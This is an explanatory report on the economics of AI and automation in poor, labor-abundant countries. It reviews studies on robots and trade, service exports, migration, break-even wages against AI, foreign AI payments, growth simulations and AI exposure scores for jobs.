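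Other economists have found that automation abroad raised poor countries' exports. Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, estimate that a 10 percent rise in a rich country's robot density increases its imports from less developed countries in the same industry by 6.1 percent. Robots lower costs, so factories in the rich country produce more and need more parts, including imported ones. The rich country's exports to less developed countries rise by more, 11.8 percent, so the poorer countries' trade balance in that industry worsens.

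Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023), in *North-South Trade*, help explain the disagreement. They matched the exports of firms in four Latin American countries to robots in the countries that bought their goods. A firm's exports fell when robots spread in its own industry abroad and rose when they spread in the industries that used its products, and the gains appear to have been larger overall. A maker of car seats might lose sales if foreign seat makers automate, but gain if foreign car factories do. Mexico was unusually vulnerable because so many of its exports were assembled goods that US robots could produce. Faber points out that when Bastos and his co-authors looked at the United States alone, they no longer found a rise in imports from developing countries.

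Robots do not seem to have prevented labor-abundant countries from growing through factory exports before 2022. They modestly reduced employment in countries that did assembly work for nearby rich customers, and probably raised sales for countries that supplied parts. The fall in manufacturing's job share that Rodrik documents is much larger than anything these studies attribute to robots, and competition from Asian exporters explains more of it than robots do.

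### The case for exporting services

As factories hired fewer people, some economists hoped that office work could provide jobs instead. In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), the trade economist Richard Baldwin predicted that better telecommunications and machine translation would let people in poor countries work in rich countries' offices without leaving home, which he calls telemigration. He and Rikard Forslid later argued that factories would employ few people while services became easier to trade, so developing countries might grow by exporting services, as India has, rather than manufactured goods, as China has.

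Gaurav Nayyar, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Elwyn Davies, then economists at the World Bank, were more cautious in 2021, arguing that the services that raise productivity fastest are rarely the ones that provide the most jobs. Factories had raised incomes partly because they could sell to the whole world, spread their costs over large volumes and keep adopting better methods. Software, finance and consulting firms can now do the same. Shops, restaurants and hairdressers employ far more people with little education, but most of these businesses sell only to nearby customers and improve slowly.

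Early evidence on AI was reassuring. Katherine Stapleton and Layla O'Kane found that British firms that built up machine-learning skills between 2012 and 2018 bought more business services from poorer countries, especially India. In a 2019 World Bank survey of 300 Indian technology and outsourcing firms, about two-thirds of executives expected AI to increase their firms' total employment. Both studies predate generative AI, so they do not cover exporters' experience since 2022.

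But even at their peak, these industries were small compared with the number of young people. India's software industry association counted about 5 million technology and outsourcing workers in 2022, after roughly three decades of growth. About 24 million Indians will reach working age each year over the next decade, so the industry's entire workforce equals about 11 weeks of new working-age people. In its best year, the industry added around 450,000 jobs, or about one for every 50 people who will reach working age in a year. Even if each worker's spending and contracts supported three more jobs elsewhere, a generous assumption, the total would equal only ten months of new working-age people.

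The Philippines did better than India for its size. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.6 million people in 2022, or about 3 percent of the country's workers, compared with about 1 percent in India. Manufacturing typically employed close to 20 percent of workers at its peak. The Philippine industry's entire workforce was smaller than the roughly 2 million Filipinos who reach working age each year.

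Education is the other limit on service exports. A sewing line can train a woman who left school at 12, but a call center that serves American customers needs fluent English, and a software firm usually wants a degree. Rodrik argued in 2015 that finance and information technology could raise productivity as factories had, but could not absorb the kind of workers that poor countries have in abundance. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only about one young person in ten goes to college or university. The Center for Global Development notes that more than half of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the end of primary school.

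An industry like this can still matter to a country's growth without employing many people, because each worker produces a lot. If AI replaced these workers, few people would lose their jobs directly, but the country could lose export earnings and the tax revenue and spending that support other people's jobs. If AI instead helped them produce more, growth could rise while the number of jobs hardly changed.

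### Raising productivity in services sold at home

In 2024, Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz proposed a strategy that relies less on exports. They expect manufacturing to employ too few people, and want governments to concentrate on the green transition and on services that employ many people domestically, such as shops, restaurants, transport and care. Most workers who leave farming in poor countries already end up in this kind of work, so making it more productive would raise many incomes directly.

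The Center for Global Development lists tools that differ from the tariffs and factory subsidies of older industrial policy: training designed with employers, local public investment, partnerships between city governments and firms, and support for technology that augments workers instead of replacing them. A city might train care workers to a standard that clinics recognize, or give street traders covered stalls with electricity and a cheap way to order stock together.

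Higher productivity can reduce the number of jobs. Suppose training and a phone app let each hairdresser serve 20 percent more customers, and prices fall as a result. If people then want 30 percent more haircuts, the trade needs about 8 percent more hairdressers. If they want only 10 percent more, it needs about 8 percent fewer. Demand may well grow less than productivity. Rodrik wrote in 2015 that most local services can grow only as fast as incomes in the rest of the economy.

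The proposal is more convincing if it aims for better work rather than more work. Many people in informal services are idle for much of the day, and a street trader who doubles her sales hasn't necessarily put anyone out of work. Cheaper transport and food also leave other households with more to spend. But countries have little experience of growing fast this way, and nobody has shown that such programs work for millions of people at once. The proposal is still the most plausible plan for the majority who will never work in an export factory or a call center, though also the least tested.

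### Working abroad

Some young people could instead move to countries that are short of workers. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one usually earns several times as much for similar work, and sends part of it home. Rich countries' populations are aging, so they need more people to provide care, build houses and harvest crops. Hirsch concludes that it is too early to say automation will remove that need. He points to a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which employers expected some of the largest job growth among farmworkers, delivery drivers, builders and nurses, whose work is hard to automate.

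Migration affects the demographic dividend because emigrants are mostly of working age, and their departure lowers the working-age share of the population at home. Their remittances raise household incomes but don't count as domestic output, so a country can become better off through migration with little of the gain appearing in its growth figures. Some of the most educated workers may also leave, which makes it harder to build the service industries described above.

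Language and qualification rules determine how many people can work abroad. The Center for Global Development compares programs in Japan and Germany. Since 2008, Japan has admitted only a few thousand nurses and care workers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam under trade agreements. Candidates must pass Japan's licensing exams in Japanese, and only about 7 percent of the nurses have done so. Germany relaxed its language rules in 2023–24, allowed some migrants to get their qualifications recognized after arrival, and issued about 200,000 work visas in the first year.

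Even Germany's program is small next to Africa's needs. About 33 million people a year will reach working age in Sub-Saharan Africa over the next decade. If all of those German visas had gone to young Africans, they would have covered about 0.6 percent of one year's group. Covering 30 percent would require fifty countries to run programs of the same size and admit only Africans, at a time when voters in many rich countries want less immigration.

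## Economic models of AI in countries with cheap labor

Almost every economic model of AI in poor countries starts from one rule about firms. A firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person, allowing for how much the person gets done:

use AI if (cost of AI per unit of work) < (hourly wage) ÷ (units of work per hour)

A call-center worker who costs $10 an hour and settles six queries an hour costs $1.67 per query. A worker who costs $5 an hour but settles only three queries an hour costs the same per query. Low pay therefore protects a job only as long as AI costs more per query than the worker does, and the price of AI has been falling fast.

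### The wage at which software wins

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, cites Stanford AI Index prices for models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard multiple-choice test. The price of such a model fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024.

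To see what this does to an offshore worker, suppose that a long customer query uses 50,000 tokens, because the software rereads the conversation at every step. The tokens cost $1.00 at the 2022 price and about a third of a cent at the 2024 price. The client also has to connect the software to its records and check its answers, which might cost another 50 cents a query. Finally, suppose the software fails on 30 percent of queries and a person has to handle those from the beginning. Software is then the cheaper choice whenever the hourly cost of a worker exceeds:

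break-even wage = (queries per hour × AI cost per query) ÷ (1 − share of queries that a person must redo)

| Costs counted | Break-even at November 2022 price | Break-even at October 2024 price |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $6.00 an hour | $0.02 an hour |
| Tokens, plus 50 cents a query for integration and checking | $9.00 | $3.02 |
| The same, with people redoing 30 percent of queries | $12.86 | $4.32 |

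When work can move abroad, software has to cost less than offshore labor, so cheap labor abroad delays automation in rich countries too. A client paying an offshore call center $10 an hour would have kept its human agents in 2022 but had reason to replace many of them in 2024. An American company paying its own staff $30 an hour would have saved money with software in either year, but in 2022 it would have saved more by moving the work offshore.

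By late 2024, the price of tokens had little effect on the break-even wage in this example. Free tokens would lower it only from $4.32 to $4.29. Reducing the failure rate from 30 to 10 percent would lower it to $3.36, and halving the integration and checking costs would lower it to $2.17. A better model, at $5 per million tokens and a 10 percent failure rate, would raise the break-even wage to $5.00, but it can still be worth paying for because fewer customers have to explain their problem twice.

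AI can also raise the break-even wage by making workers more productive. If suggested replies let an agent resolve nine queries an hour instead of six, and the tool costs very little, the break-even wage rises from $4.32 to $6.47. Each agent is then harder to replace, although the call center needs a third fewer agents to handle the same number of queries.

Pay can also fall. A call center that charges $10 an hour might keep its client by charging $4, if its staff accept lower pay. Economists call the lowest pay a person will accept the reservation wage. It is probably low in a country with many young people and few good jobs, so cheaper AI may reduce pay before it reduces employment. Models that let wages fall freely tend to produce very different results from models that don't.

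### Capital moves to rich countries

Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and three colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modeled how the firm's rule affects whole economies in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2022). They compare a rich country and a poor one that differ only in how much they produce with the same workers and machines. Both use labor, ordinary capital and "robots", their word for any capital that closely substitutes for workers, including software.

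Wages are higher in the rich country, so its firms already use more robots, and the country therefore gains more when robots improve. Better robots also make the buildings and machines around them more valuable, again mostly in the rich country, so investors move money there. The poor country ends up with less capital than it would have had, and its output falls for a time, both in absolute terms and relative to the rich country.

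In a second version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor country has many of these workers and exports the goods they make. As robots get better, the world price of those goods falls, so each unit of the country's exports buys fewer imports (its terms of trade worsen). The country's output can be permanently lower.

These results depend on robots being close substitutes for workers. If robots mainly helped workers, better robots would raise the demand for labor in both countries. The model also fits factory robots more closely than generative AI. A factory in Kenya has to buy and install a robot, whereas a Kenyan accounting firm can rent a model that runs in a data center in Virginia. Some of the investment is also going to poorer countries. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Brazil, India, Malaysia and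 Thailand among the middle-income countries where companies are investing heavily in data centers. Countries without reliable electricity are less likely to attract data centers.

Politics may keep capital out of poor countries even where it would earn a good return. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models how barriers between rival blocs reduce investment in economies where capital is scarce and productive. The barriers also make AI more expensive to adopt, because a few countries supply most of the specialized equipment. Economies that lag in AI suffer more in the model because they depend on foreign money and technology to catch up. Alonso and his colleagues assume that investors can move money freely, so their poor country loses capital for a different reason, but the two effects could occur together.

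### The falling price of labor

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a technology that replaces labor can make a labor-abundant country poorer even as the world as a whole becomes richer. People in such a country mostly have their labor to sell, so their income falls when the technology makes labor less valuable.

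Suppose a country sells 100 million hours of office work abroad at $10 an hour and earns $1 billion. AI then does the same work for $6 an hour, and the country has to match that price. If it sells the same number of hours, it earns $600 million, and its foreign customers save the other $400 million. It would have to sell two-thirds more hours to earn as much as before.

In principle, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Governments can partly do this within a country through taxes and benefits, but no institution does it on a large scale between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz also stress that software is expensive to develop and nearly free to copy, so a few companies can serve the whole world and keep the profits. Most poor countries have no such companies to tax.

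The argument depends on AI reducing the overall demand for labor. Earlier machines also replaced people in particular tasks, but they made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that workers produced. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI could be different, and the possibility becomes more serious as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work.

AI's direct effect on poor countries through export earnings is limited for now because most people there sell to each other. If exported office work provides 5 percent of a country's income and its price falls by 40 percent, the country loses about 2 percent of its income. That is a large one-time loss, but much smaller than the loss if AI also replaced its farmers, builders and shopkeepers. The greater long-run loss may be the office jobs that a growing industry would have created for the next generation.

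### Basic and sophisticated AI in office work

When companies offshore office work, they usually keep the harder tasks in rich countries. A customer service agent in Manila, for example, answers the questions she can and passes the rest to a specialist in Chicago. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) models this division of labor with two regions, an advanced economy and an emerging one. In each, the most knowledgeable people solve difficult problems and others do routine work. Before AI, the advanced economy exports problem-solving and the emerging economy does routine work.

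Models of this type, known as knowledge hierarchies, rest on a simple calculation:

workers per specialist = 1 ÷ (specialist's time per question × share of problems the workers can't solve)

Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and a specialist needs 12 minutes to answer a question. If workers need help with half of their problems, one specialist can support 10 of them. If they need help with only a fifth, the specialist can support 25. A specialist can therefore support more workers when those workers know more, and the specialist's help makes them more productive.

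Ide and Talamas treat AI as a technology that turns computing power into agents, each a perfect substitute for a person with a given level of knowledge. In their model, all the computing power is in the advanced economy, and the outcome depends on how much the agents know.

In this model, basic AI can solve about the same problems as an ordinary routine worker. Firms everywhere can use AI agents for routine work, so they need more people to solve the problems the agents can't. The best-qualified people in the emerging economy move from routine work to problem-solving. The advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving fall, and the emerging economy may even become an exporter of it. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, which explains the model for business readers, describes this as a possible reversal of a pattern dating to the 1980s.

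Sophisticated AI knows as much as a specialist. Because the computing power is in the advanced economy, the supply of problem-solving grows there. The additional specialists, human and artificial, need people to do routine work. The emerging economy has many such workers, so it specializes further in routine work.

In this model, routine jobs stay offshore when AI is more capable. This counterintuitive result probably depends on each AI agent having a single level of knowledge that makes it most valuable in one role. Real systems can both advise workers and do routine work. A company that rents an AI system to advise its call-center agents can also use it to talk to customers, as long as that is cheaper than the agents. By late 2026, the strongest systems could finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, which puts them closer to the model's sophisticated AI, but clients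 were also buying AI to do routine work.

A shift toward problem-solving would not necessarily help most office workers either. Autonomous AI, which can carry out long tasks without a person directing it, benefits the most knowledgeable workers. IESE Insight explains that the least knowledgeable may lose their jobs or end up with weaker managers, because the best managers prefer to work with AI agents. A country like the Philippines could then export more valuable services while employing fewer people in the industry.

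This model builds on Ide and Talamas's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which explains how AI differs from offshoring. Offshoring gives a firm access to people with many different levels of knowledge, while AI lets it automate knowledge work at scale, including work that relies on judgment and experience rather than written rules.

In Ide and Talamas's model, a worldwide restriction on how autonomous AI can be shifts some of the gains to lower-skilled workers. If only the emerging economy bans autonomous AI, its lower-skilled workers gain little and its most knowledgeable people lose. The Philippines or Bangladesh therefore can't do much for its call-center staff by acting alone.

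### Formal and informal jobs

In poor countries, people who lose formal jobs often move into informal work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this by simulating a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. Formal firms produce goods for trade using capital, workers and imported AI. Informal firms use only labor and sell locally, and each extra informal worker adds less output than the one before. Workers move freely between the two sectors.

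The model's central number is the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. It measures how strongly firms shift toward AI when AI gets cheaper:

(AI used per worker) is proportional to (wage ÷ price of AI)^σ

The elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is σ. If the price of AI halves, wages stay the same and σ is 1.5, firms use about 2.8 times as much AI per worker, so their spending on AI per worker rises by 41 percent. If σ is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and spending on AI per worker falls by 13 percent. As AI gets cheaper, its share of firms' spending on AI and labor rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

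Montes-Rojas and his colleagues lower the price of AI by 1 percent and add up the effects over five years. Formal employment rises when σ is 0.8 and falls slightly when σ is 1.5. Informal employment rises in both cases, and rises more when AI helps formal workers, because better-paid people buy more from informal sellers. Wages also rise in both cases, but nearly four times as much when σ is 0.8.

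In the main version of the model, formal employment starts to fall only when σ reaches about 1.35, above the textbook threshold of 1. The threshold is higher because cheaper AI also leads firms to invest and produce more, which creates formal jobs. It rises to about 1.88 if consumers readily replace informal goods with formal ones when prices change.

Nobody has measured σ for AI in Latin America, Africa or South Asia. Montes-Rojas and colleagues take a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from studies of which jobs AI could do, but those studies are indirect evidence at best. σ probably also varies by job, with a higher value for typing invoices than for nursing.

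Three features of the model make it too optimistic about a large shock. First, it studies a 1 percent fall in the price of AI that fades over a few years, using a method that is accurate only for small changes. The price of GPT-3.5-level models fell by more than 99 percent in two years and has not recovered. Second, the model has no unemployment. Third, it assumes workers move freely between formal and informal jobs, so both pay the same and a clerk who becomes a street seller loses no pay. In practice, that loss would be one of the main costs of automation.

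### Paying foreign suppliers

A country that rents AI from abroad also has to pay for it in foreign currency. Levy Yeyati, an economist in Buenos Aires, builds his model around that bill. He divides the economy into tradable goods, local services that AI can do in part (accounting for local clients, for example), and services that only people can do, such as care. When the country's trade balances, its total spending is:

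E = (1 − μT) × YT ÷ (γT + γN × μN)

- E is what residents spend, which in this model also equals their income (before sales taxes).
- YT is the value of tradable output, including what residents buy themselves.
- μT and μN are the shares of revenue that tradable firms and local service firms pay to foreign AI suppliers.
- γT and γN are the shares of spending that go on tradable goods and on those local services.

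Because the country has to pay for its imports, its tradable output must cover residents' purchases of tradable goods and the AI bills of both sectors. This means YT = γT × E + μT × YT + γN × μN × E, which can be rearranged to give the formula.

With γT = 0.3, γN = 0.4, μT = 0.1 and tradable output of 100, spending is 90 ÷ 0.30 = 300 if local service firms buy no foreign AI. If they start paying a tenth of their revenue to foreign suppliers, spending falls by about 12 percent, to 90 ÷ 0.34, or about 265, even though these payments equal only 4 percent of residents' spending. The wages that the payments replace were spent at other local businesses, whose owners and workers spent the money in turn, while payments to foreign suppliers leave the country at once. Tradable output would have to rise by about 13 percent to restore the original spending.

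AI also makes local services cheaper, so residents don't necessarily consume 12 percent less. If the prices of those services fell by about 27 percent and other prices stayed the same, residents could buy as much as before. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates separate conditions for income and consumption and finds cases in which income falls while consumption rises.

Much depends on how the supplier and the customer divide the savings from replacing a worker with AI. In the model, the supplier charges its own cost plus a share of the difference between that cost and the cost of a human worker. The customer gets the whole saving if that share is zero and almost none if it is close to one, since AI then costs nearly as much as the worker it replaces.

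Levy Yeyati uses Brazil's 2014 national accounts, which predate generative AI, to calculate how large the supplier's share must be for wider use of AI to reduce the country's output, after subtracting payments to suppliers. The threshold is about 0.15 in local services, even if the AI costs the supplier almost nothing to run, and about 0.66 for tradable goods. Exporters can use cheaper work to sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency to pay for AI, while an accounting firm with only local clients can't.

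The thresholds also imply a maximum price for AI. In the call-center example, a person costs $1.67 a query, so any firm will buy from a foreign supplier that charges $1.00. With the Brazilian figures, a tradable firm that switches at that price also raises the country's output, because the country's break-even price is about $1.10. A local service firm that switches saves money too but lowers the country's output, because the break-even price in that case is about 24 cents. The loss falls on the workers and businesses that used to receive the firm's spending.

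Levy Yeyati repeated the calculation with Mexico's accounts and got 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for tradables. The local threshold ranged from about 0.14 to 0.28, depending on the year and how industries were classified. He did not measure how much of the savings suppliers actually keep. Token prices have fallen rapidly, which suggests that competition between suppliers has been strong, at least for older models. Strong competition makes the favorable case more likely.

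The losses also depend on wages having already fallen to the reservation wage, the lowest pay workers will accept. In that case, people whom AI replaces stop working because nobody offers them that much. If wages can fall further, displaced workers find other work, though perhaps at lower pay, and wider use of AI raises output. The second case seems closer to the truth in most of Africa and South Asia, where people who lose a job usually turn to informal work, so the harm there would mainly be lower pay. Brazil's stronger unemployment benefits and pensions make the first case more plausible there.

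Falling export prices worsen the outlook in either case. In the model with Brazilian figures, once wages are at the reservation wage, a 10 percent fall in the price of tradable goods lowers income by about 22 percent and consumption by about 13 percent. India and the Philippines could face a fall of this kind if AI lowers the price of office work, because their exports would earn less while they paid foreign suppliers for AI.

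Switching back to human workers may also become harder. Levy Yeyati extends the model to a second period, when firms renew their contracts. If few people in the country still know how to do the work, hiring them costs more, and the AI supplier can raise its price. Each firm ignores its own small effect on the country's skills, so the problem can grow even if no firm makes a mistake. This risk is smaller when customers can easily switch suppliers.

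### Simulations that find gains

Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth with large multi-country models usually find that poor countries gain, though by less than rich ones. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each industry over ten years:

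productivity gain = (gain on tasks where people use AI) × (share of tasks AI can help with) × (rise in the share of firms using AI)

One study assumes that AI raises productivity by 30 percent on each task it helps with, a figure based on experiments with workers. If AI can help with 40 percent of an industry's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity rises by 4.8 percent over the decade, or about 0.47 percent a year. If use rises by only 10 points, the gain is 0.12 percent a year. The study then puts these gains into a model of trade between 76 countries and adds an allowance for extra investment.

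In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of income per head in OECD countries. Across slow, medium and fast scenarios, Indonesia and South Africa gain 0.05 to 0.25 points, and India and China gain 0.4 to 1 point. The upper half of India's range would exceed the 0.56 points a year that a country gains when its working-age share rises from 55 to 65 percent over 30 years. However, the Indian and Chinese figures assume fast adoption. The published results omit Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and every African country except South Africa.

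Cheaper imports don't make up for not adopting AI at home. In Filippucci and colleagues' model, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year if every other country adopts AI and it doesn't. It can buy cheaper foreign goods and services, but its exporters lose sales to rivals that use AI. For Britain, which specializes in finance, and Israel, which specializes in software, this loss of competitiveness alone subtracts about 0.2 points a year, about a quarter of their total gain when every country adopts AI. They also miss the productivity gains from using AI themselves. India is probably vulnerable in the same way, since the industries most affected by AI provide nearly 30 percent of its exports.

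In the World Bank's growth scenarios, AI raises growth less in developing economies than in rich ones. In the most optimistic case, it raises the average growth that developing economies can sustain in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. In rich countries, it raises that rate from 1.2 percent to between 1.3 and 3.6 percent, depending on the scenario. The Bank expects more people in poor countries to use AI, but in its baseline scenario the gap in use between rich and poor countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035. Young countries could therefore get richer because of AI and still fall further behind rich ones.

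These simulations show gains partly because of their assumptions. Both assume that AI lets the same resources produce more, and mainly estimate how much more. Filippucci and colleagues hold the employed share of the population constant, so everyone AI displaces finds other work. If the employed share of working-age people instead fell from 60 to 59 percent over the decade, income per head would grow about 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly. That would cancel about two-thirds of even the highest estimated gain for Indonesia and South Africa.

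The OECD and Harvard researchers also leave out the cost of producing AI because they assume competition will pass the savings on to users. Levy Yeyati's model shows how much can change when suppliers keep part of those savings. The researchers don't include reshoring either, though they mention customer service as work that companies might bring home. That omission matters more than the average growth figures for countries whose best hope is to export office work. But the pessimistic models all leave out some likely benefits, such as children learning more with AI tutors and clinics making fewer mistakes.

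Trade forecasts are more optimistic still. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, according to the World Bank. Spread evenly over 15 years, that would be about 2 percent a year. AI can make it cheaper to sell abroad by translating contracts, speeding up customs checks and helping small firms find foreign customers. With AI translation, a Kenyan designer who writes poor German could work for clients in Munich.

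More trade doesn't guarantee higher incomes, however, because payments for foreign AI count as trade too. In the worked example from Levy Yeyati's formula, the country's net exports of goods roughly double, from 10 to about 21, to pay a larger AI bill, while its residents' income falls by 12 percent. The World Bank also expects AI to favor countries with plenty of capital, and possibly those with many highly skilled workers, so the extra trade may do little for a country whose main advantage is cheap labor.

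## Estimates of which jobs AI could do

The price of AI matters only for tasks that AI can do. Economists estimate how much work AI can do by giving jobs exposure scores, which measure the degree to which AI could technically do or assist with a job's tasks. These scores don't predict job loss, since a worker in a highly exposed job might lose it, get more done in it, or notice no change because her employer never buys the software.

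A far smaller share of jobs is exposed to AI in poor countries than in rich ones, mainly because fewer people work in offices. But in Africa and South Asia, the exposed jobs include much of the work that educated young people hope to get.

### How to calculate an exposure score

Most of the recent international estimates start from scores that the International Labour Organization (ILO) published in 2025 with NASK, a Polish research institute. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, use these scores and describe the steps:

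1. List the tasks in each job. The ILO team used 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data, because the international classification of occupations doesn't break jobs down in enough detail.
2. Score each task. The team asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the team trained a model on them to predict a score for every task.
3. Average the task scores within each occupation.
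4. Multiply each occupation's average by its share of a country's workers, and add up the results.

This invented example covers three occupations. Task scores run from 0, where AI can do none of the task, to 1, where it can do all of it. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a job's task scores lie from their average.

| Occupation | Scores of four tasks | Average | Spread | Share of workers, poor country | Share of workers, rich country |
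|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 70% | 5% |
| Shop assistant | 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 25% | 55% |
| Invoice clerk | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 5% | 40% |

The poor country's exposure is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.19, and the rich country's is 0.46. Each job has the same score in both countries, so the whole difference comes from the mix of jobs.

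An average like this can mislead in very poor countries. Farmers account for more than a third of the poor country's 0.19 because there are so many of them, even though their score is tiny. In Burundi, subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for nearly 70 percent of the exposure that Murugan and colleagues calculate, although AI can do very little of their work.

Counting the workers in exposed jobs avoids this problem. The ILO's researchers also use the spread to distinguish automation from augmentation. They treat a job as open to automation if AI could do most of its tasks fairly well, as with the invoice clerk. They treat it as open to augmentation if AI could do some tasks but not others, as with the shop assistant, because the worker would probably keep the job and use AI for part of it. In the example, 5 percent of the poor country's workers have jobs open to automation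 and 25 percent have jobs open to augmentation, compared with 40 and 55 percent in the rich country.

Both methods treat a job as a list of separate tasks, but tasks often depend on each other. If a clerk has to phone a supplier before anyone can pay an invoice, the firm still needs a clerk even if software does everything else. Two jobs with the same average score can therefore differ in whether firms still need people to do them.

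### How many jobs are exposed

Three publications from 2026 combine the ILO scores with employment data: the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the study by Murugan and colleagues, and *Disruption without Dividend?* by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler. The World Bank bases its figures on the third. An error in the scores would affect all three, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

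Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a different method. They had a language model judge 18,797 American task descriptions separately for each of 124 economies. They also counted automation by robots and ordinary software, so their figures are not comparable with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Coverage | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank: jobs open to automation | 137 countries | 4.5% (low- and middle-income countries) | 14.2% (high-income countries) |
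| World Bank: jobs open to augmentation | 137 countries | 16.2% (low- and middle-income countries) | 18.7% (high-income countries) |
| Gmyrek and colleagues: all exposed jobs | 135 countries | about 15% (low-income countries) | about 32% (high-income countries) |
| Murugan and colleagues: average score, from 0 to 1 | 141 countries | 0.14 (Burundi) | 0.37 (Luxembourg) |
| Garg and colleagues: tasks open to any kind of automation | 124 economies | 3.3% (South Sudan) | 61.6% (China) |

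The World Bank estimates that the share of jobs open to automation is about three times as high in rich countries as in poor ones, but the share open to augmentation is only slightly higher. These estimates alone would suggest that poor countries have almost as much to gain from AI as rich countries and much less to lose.

An earlier World Bank study by Gabriel Demombynes and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion using data on individual workers in 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. The World Bank's blog post on the study, *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, reports that AI is less likely to affect jobs in low-income countries than in high-income ones.

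Murugan and colleagues find that the share of jobs in office and knowledge work alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation in their scores across countries. That share is 61 percent in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique.

The scores also predict actual use of AI. A country whose score is 0.10 higher has about 20 more users of generative AI per 100 working-age people. But the score adds almost nothing to a prediction that already includes a country's income and its share of office workers. A national exposure score is therefore little more useful for comparing countries than the share of office workers.

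Neither Murugan's study nor Gmyrek's covers China. Gmyrek and colleagues cover 135 countries that together have 67 percent of the world's workers, but only some of those countries publish detailed data on occupations. For the rest, the researchers used average exposure figures from a similar country, matched on income, internet use, population, region and broad job mix.

### Who has the exposed jobs

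Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 32.5 percent of university graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, close to the 37.7 percent in high-income countries. The overall gap between poor and rich countries is large because so few workers in poor countries are graduates.

Exposure also rises with household income. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs exposed to AI, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. Most jobs open to automation pay about the national median or more. In India, the 14 percent of workers with office jobs earn about 30 percent of all wages. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 percent of economic growth, according to the World Bank.

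Young workers are more likely than older ones to hold jobs open to automation. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 have such jobs, compared with about 4 percent of those aged 56 to 65. Women are more likely than men to have them, since many women work as clerks and secretaries. In high-income countries, 17 percent of women and 11 percent of men have such jobs, compared with 10 percent of women and 6 percent of men in upper-middle-income countries. In low-income countries, both shares are below 3 percent.

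These patterns explain how a country can have few exposed jobs and still lose an important route out of poverty. Suppose that, without AI, clerks in the example's poor country would have grown from 5 to 25 percent of workers over 30 years, as farmers' children finished school and found office jobs. An exposure estimate made today counts only the first 5 percent. If AI took over the clerks' work, the country would lose those jobs and the four times as many it would otherwise have created.

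In countries that are now rich, clerical work gave many women their first paid jobs and gave young people a way into better ones. Poor countries may never get many of these jobs, a possibility that Gmyrek and colleagues call a "white-collar bypass" and compare to premature deindustrialization.

Exposure scores don't measure this kind of loss, and can make the people affected by it look safe. Murugan and colleagues find that women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions, because so many women there work in farming or household businesses. Women in both countries have lower scores partly because they haven't yet got the office jobs that AI might do.

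The bypass is a plausible guess that no exposure study tests. Some of the missing jobs would never have existed. Even India's software and outsourcing industry, the most successful of its kind, employs few people compared with the number reaching working age there. AI might also open office work to more people. The World Bank points out that if AI reduces the expertise a job requires, people with less training can enter it, which could increase employment. For example, a school leaver with weak English might be able to handle foreign customers' emails if software corrects her replies. If AI does eliminate the office jobs these countries are counting on, it will probably hurt growth and the hopes of educated young people much more than total employment.

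### Workers without internet access

A shop assistant needs an internet connection to get help from a chatbot, so Gmyrek and colleagues checked which exposed workers were online. They used data or predictions for about 50 countries, which together have 43 percent of the world's workers.

The study found that most people in jobs open to automation already had internet access, even in poor countries, while many people whose jobs AI could augment did not. In low-income countries, 13 percent of graduates have jobs open to automation, and 72 percent of those graduates are online. Shop assistants, whose jobs AI could augment, make up 6.7 percent of workers in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau. Across the countries studied, 67 million of the 442 million jobs that AI could augment belong to people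 without internet access. The true number without access is probably higher, because many of the poorest countries have no suitable data.

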